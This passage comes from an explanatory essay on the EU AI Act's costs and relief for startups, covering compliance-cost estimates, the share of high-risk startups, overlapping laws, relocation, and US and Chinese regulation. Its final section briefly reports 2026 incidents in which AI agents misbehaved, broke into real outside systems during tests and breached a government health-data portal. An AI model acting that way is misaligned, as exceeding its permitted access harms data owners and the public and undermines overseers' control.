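| Regulatory sandboxes | Articles 57 and 58 | Supervised testing with official guidance, normally free of charge; no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith |
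| Priority and advice | Article 62 | First access to the sandboxes, training and a contact point for questions |
| Lower fees | Article 62 | Cheaper conformity assessments, in proportion to its size |
| Simpler paperwork | Articles 11 and 63 | A shorter form for technical documentation and, for the smallest firms, simpler quality management |
| Lower caps on fines | Article 99 | A maximum fine at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher |

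The cap on fines makes the largest difference on paper. If the CV-sorting startup has a turnover of €2 million and breaches its high-risk duties, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or €60,000. For a corporation with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum for the same breach is €60 million. But authorities can also order a company to withdraw its system from the market, and a startup with only one product might not survive that.

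The lower fees help only companies that need an outside body for the conformity assessment, and the CV-sorting startup does not need one.

Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Wanat that the sandboxes would give guidance and legal certainty to companies with no experience of red tape, and help them reach the market much faster. Mazzini is less sure. He asks whether the authorities will have enough staff to help, whether founders will want to spend time on the sandboxes, and whether the companies that need them most will be able to get in.

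The Commission also offers help outside the Act, which partly answers Thelen's complaint about expensive computing power. In January 2024 it announced that AI startups would get access to Europe's public supercomputers (European Commission, *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs*, 2024). The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), summarising Virkkunen's account, reported that by April 2026 there were 19 "AI Factories" at such computers and €1 billion in funding calls for the use of AI in strategic sectors. These sums are much smaller than the American investment plans that Thelen cites.

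### What people close to the Act concede

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act, has become one of its most informed critics. In August 2024, the month it entered into force, Bloomberg quoted him as fearing that the law had set the bar too high. In a written question, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024), a French member of the European Parliament repeated the remark and asked whether the Commission agreed. According to the question, he feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European companies to the benefit of American technology giants, which is almost exactly Thelen's argument.

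He gave his reasons at greater length to Spence. The relief for small companies helps, he said, but does not "fundamentally shift the burden of compliance", because no company is exempt for being small. He said the Act therefore favours large companies with money and lawyers. He would have exempted small firms from some duties and started with a few clearly defined high-risk uses, sector by sector. He now finds the European model too complex, broad and rigid, but says he still believes in regulating AI.

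Kai Zenner, who worked on the negotiations and advises Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, criticised how the EU enforces its rules. In a 2024 interview with Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*, he called the Act's system of authorities overly complex and regretted that negotiators had not agreed on a single contact point for companies. He feared that a shortage of money and experts could make the whole law fail. His remark about legal uncertainty concerned EU digital law more broadly. He had helped to count 116 EU digital laws, and he said that even the Commission did not seem to have a complete overview of them.

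Serving commissioners concede less, but Brunner said that Europe has to learn flexibility and innovation from the United States, and Virkkunen wants to make the EU "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses. Their colleague Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, opposed "stopping the clock" on the Act in September 2025, according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*. Less than two months later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk duties. A week before the proposal, Virkkunen said the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles" of the Act, as quoted in Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025).

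Someone can support the Act's purpose and still criticize how lawmakers built it. They can believe, for example, that a provider should test hiring software for bias before selling it, but should not need a lawyer to find out which authority is responsible. In 2023, Robin Röhm, founder of the AI startup Apheris, told Wanat that society can deal with AI's real challenges only through regulation, but that he worried about "the way it's constructed" and about unnecessary bureaucracy for fast-moving companies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* similarly looks for ways to simplify the Act without weakening its protection.

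Thelen could agree with much of this, since he has asked for better rules rather than none. He would probably disagree with Uuk and Tamkivi about the most powerful models. They want outside experts to test these models for risks including loss of control, while he has dismissed Altman's warning about that risk as a way to save money.

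## What the evidence says on the disputed points

### How many startups carry heavy duties, and at what cost

Thelen describes regulation as a burden on European companies in general, while the Act's defenders say it leaves most AI products alone. The Act's effect on a company depends heavily on its product, as two imaginary German startups with ten employees each illustrate. One sells a tool that writes product descriptions with a model bought from OpenAI or Mistral, and the other is the CV-sorting startup.

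The first startup has only the transparency and AI literacy duties, and its model supplier may do the machine-readable marking for it. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost for companies without high-risk systems at zero, which is a little too low because lawmakers added the marking duty later.

The second startup will have the full set of high-risk duties from December 2027, because the Act exempts no company for being small.

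The most detailed cost figures come from research the Commission ordered for its impact assessment. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) split the costs into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees. They estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product.

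By the same formula, a company with ten employees would pay about €177,000 to €252,000, only about a fifth less than a company with 50. Most of the cost is the same at any size, which supports Thelen on an important point. The CV-sorting startup assesses its own product, so it can subtract roughly €46,000 to €67,000 for outside audits, leaving about €130,000 to €185,000.

These numbers are rough. They rest mainly on one expert's figures, they concern the 2021 proposal, and they leave out lawyers' fees and the income a company loses if it launches later.

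### Why the published estimates differ so much

The Commission and its critics used the same research and reached very different results. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system. Benjamin Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

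| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 per system, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | A company that already has a quality management system |
| Renda and colleagues | €159,000–202,000 in the first year | 50 employees, with a quality management system to upgrade |
| Renda and colleagues | €216,000–319,000 in the first year | 50 employees, no quality management system |
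| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | A small or mid-sized company that has to set one up |
| European Commission | €100–500 million by 2025 | High-risk AI in the whole EU, without verification |
| Mueller | €31 billion over five years | The whole European economy |

Mueller's €31 billion figure is far too high. Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting all the requirements would cost a company that did none of the work already about 17 percent of its investment in an AI system. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by their think tank, CEPS, says Mueller probably applied that percentage to all AI investment in Europe, although the researchers assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would bear the cost. Companies also do some of the work anyway, such as checking that their software is accurate.

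The Commission's estimate was even lower, at 4 or 5 percent. The Commission left out human oversight, which customers pay for, and accuracy testing, which it expected any careful company to do. It also assumed that companies would do about a third of the remaining work without a law.

Mueller has a better case on the cost to a single company. The CEPS study's upper estimate for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system is €401,450, although CEPS called his €400,000 too high. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system and that counting its cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That may be true of medical device makers, who need one under other laws, but Renda and colleagues thought small companies were less likely to have one. For the CV-sorting startup,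 a six-figure bill is therefore more realistic than the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000.

### How many startups are high-risk

Startups expected high compliance costs. In late 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and its partners questioned 113 startups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms for the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). Of the 63 startups that estimated their costs, half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. A French startup could not give a figure: "We are 4 and do not have a quality referent."

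In this survey, 73 percent of the investors, or ten or eleven firms, expected startups to become less competitive. Between a third and a half of the startups thought their main product would be high-risk. The startups were judging a draft of the Act, and the final version has an opt-out for systems that pose no significant risk.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer count based on the final Act, reports a lower high-risk share. Researchers used a language model and human reviewers to sort 628 German AI startups by their website descriptions, and could classify 559. Of these, 25.4 percent had at least one high-risk use, 26.3 percent had only transparency duties, and 48.3 percent had neither. Among 111 startups working with generative AI, as the maker of the text tool does, about 13 percent were high-risk.

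The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. That estimate is hard to compare with the researchers' figure for startups, because they classed each startup by its riskiest use and ignored the opt-out. Even so, the defenders are right that most startups avoid the heavy duties, though the Commission probably underestimated how many face them.

The cost matters for those companies. The median startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk group, so a first-year bill of €130,000 to €185,000 would equal 5 to 13 percent of its funding.

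A startup can also move between the high-risk and low-risk groups without changing its technology. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of a document analysis tool that might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses only expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

### Overlapping laws

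An estimate for one law leaves out the work of reconciling it with others. In autumn 2025, Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas examined this problem for the Bertelsmann Stiftung study through 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but overlapping laws were one of their main complaints. The online bank N26 said the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with what German banking rules already require of the bank.

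The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described a dilemma that the CV-sorting startup would also face. To check whether its software disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority, the startup may need data on their ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The alliance wanted clear instructions on how to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR.

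Fifteen interviews can't show how common such problems are, and the German AI association, which represents the industry, supported the study. Some companies were also fairly relaxed about the requirements, which Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the HR company Empion, called "by no means unfeasible". Empion had begun preparing early and regarded documentation as part of good engineering. The company is the closest real counterpart to the CV-sorting startup in the study.

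### Does the Act push development abroad?

Europe is short of capital. European startups raised about $52 billion in venture capital in 2024, while American ones raised $209 billion, according to TNW's *'Europe is not the US'* (2025). If Thelen is right, European rules cause part of this gap, whereas the Act's defenders expect it to attract investment.

Europe's gap with the United States is older than the Act. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed it, American companies received 53 percent of worldwide investment in AI startups, Chinese companies 23 percent and EU companies 6 percent, according to OECD figures in the *AI Act Impact Survey*. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) points to the 1990s, when computers and the internet made American service companies much more productive and Europe missed out. He thinks factors other than regulation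 play a much bigger role in Europe's weak growth.

The Act could still widen an old gap. Investors in the 2022 survey expected high-risk startups to become less attractive, but the funding figures do not show this yet. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe sample, high-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. This is weak evidence for the Act's defenders, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet and a company that builds self-driving vehicles needs more money than one that sells marketing software.

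The *AI Act Impact Survey* reports in its summary that 16 percent of startups were considering leaving the EU or stopping their AI work, but its detailed results put the share at about 12 percent. About 16 percent expected the Act to help their business.

Documented company relocations are rare and hard to trace to the AI Act. The closest case to what Thelen predicts is Bird, a Dutch cloud communications company, which announced in February 2025 that it would move most of its operations out of Europe. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, blamed restrictive regulation and the difficulty of hiring skilled staff. Only the Act's bans and the AI literacy duty applied at that point, so Vis was reacting to the general climate or to rules still to come.

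Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer of the AI agent OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in 2026. He is the kind of talent Thelen fears Europe is losing, but the reasons he gave concerned labour and investment law, which a lighter AI Act would not have changed. Elise de Reus, co-founder of Cradle, told TNW's 2025 conference that European engineers were coming back to Europe from large American technology companies.

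The Act has probably had a different effect, delaying foreign products. Meyers writes that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused new AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. The delays hurt European companies that want to use the features but give European developers a little more time to compete.

The clearest example of a European rule stopping a product involves the GDPR, the law Thelen attacked by name. A German healthcare startup told the organisers of the 2022 survey that, because of the GDPR, it had cancelled software for predicting hospitals' demand for donated blood. The startup is anonymous, and its account is the only evidence.

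### Are the United States and China lightly regulated?

Carsten Kraus, interviewed for the Bertelsmann Stiftung study, said the AI Act would be a good law if it were binding worldwide, but a disaster for Europe's economy if only Europe has such rules. Thelen draws a similar contrast with the United States and China, but both countries tightened their control over AI in 2026.

In June a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to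 licensing, although the order says it does not create a licence requirement.

Thelen has asked for clear regulation, and the American system is less clear than the European one. In early November the US government was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). But the framework covers only the few companies that build the most powerful models. An American startup with CV-sorting software has no federal duties comparable to those in the EU AI Act, although New York City has required bias audits of such tools since 2023.

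China is stricter than the EU in one respect. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The European text tool needs neither. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The controls would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to foreign access through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Thelen could reply that export controls hardly slow down Chinese startups at home. His contrast is out of date for the most powerful models, but it still holds for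 much ordinary business software, especially in the United States.

### Are the risks serious enough to justify duties?

Thelen attributed Altman's warning about losing control over AI to OpenAI's wish to save money, but AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 that are hard to explain that way. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia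 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay is an argument for the Act's duty to report serious incidents.

Those incidents support duties for the most powerful models but have little to do with hiring software, where the main danger is discrimination. Renda and colleagues described bias and discrimination as perhaps the most widely documented AI risk to fundamental rights. But the Commission conceded in 2021 that robust and representative evidence of harm was scarce.

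Industry still uses that weakness against the Act. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DigitalEurope, argues in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) that no evidence of harm justifies tight oversight of European makers of high-tech machines and medical devices, who already have to follow other rules. Lawmakers accepted part of this complaint in the AI Omnibus, which took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, but hiring software stayed on the high-risk list.
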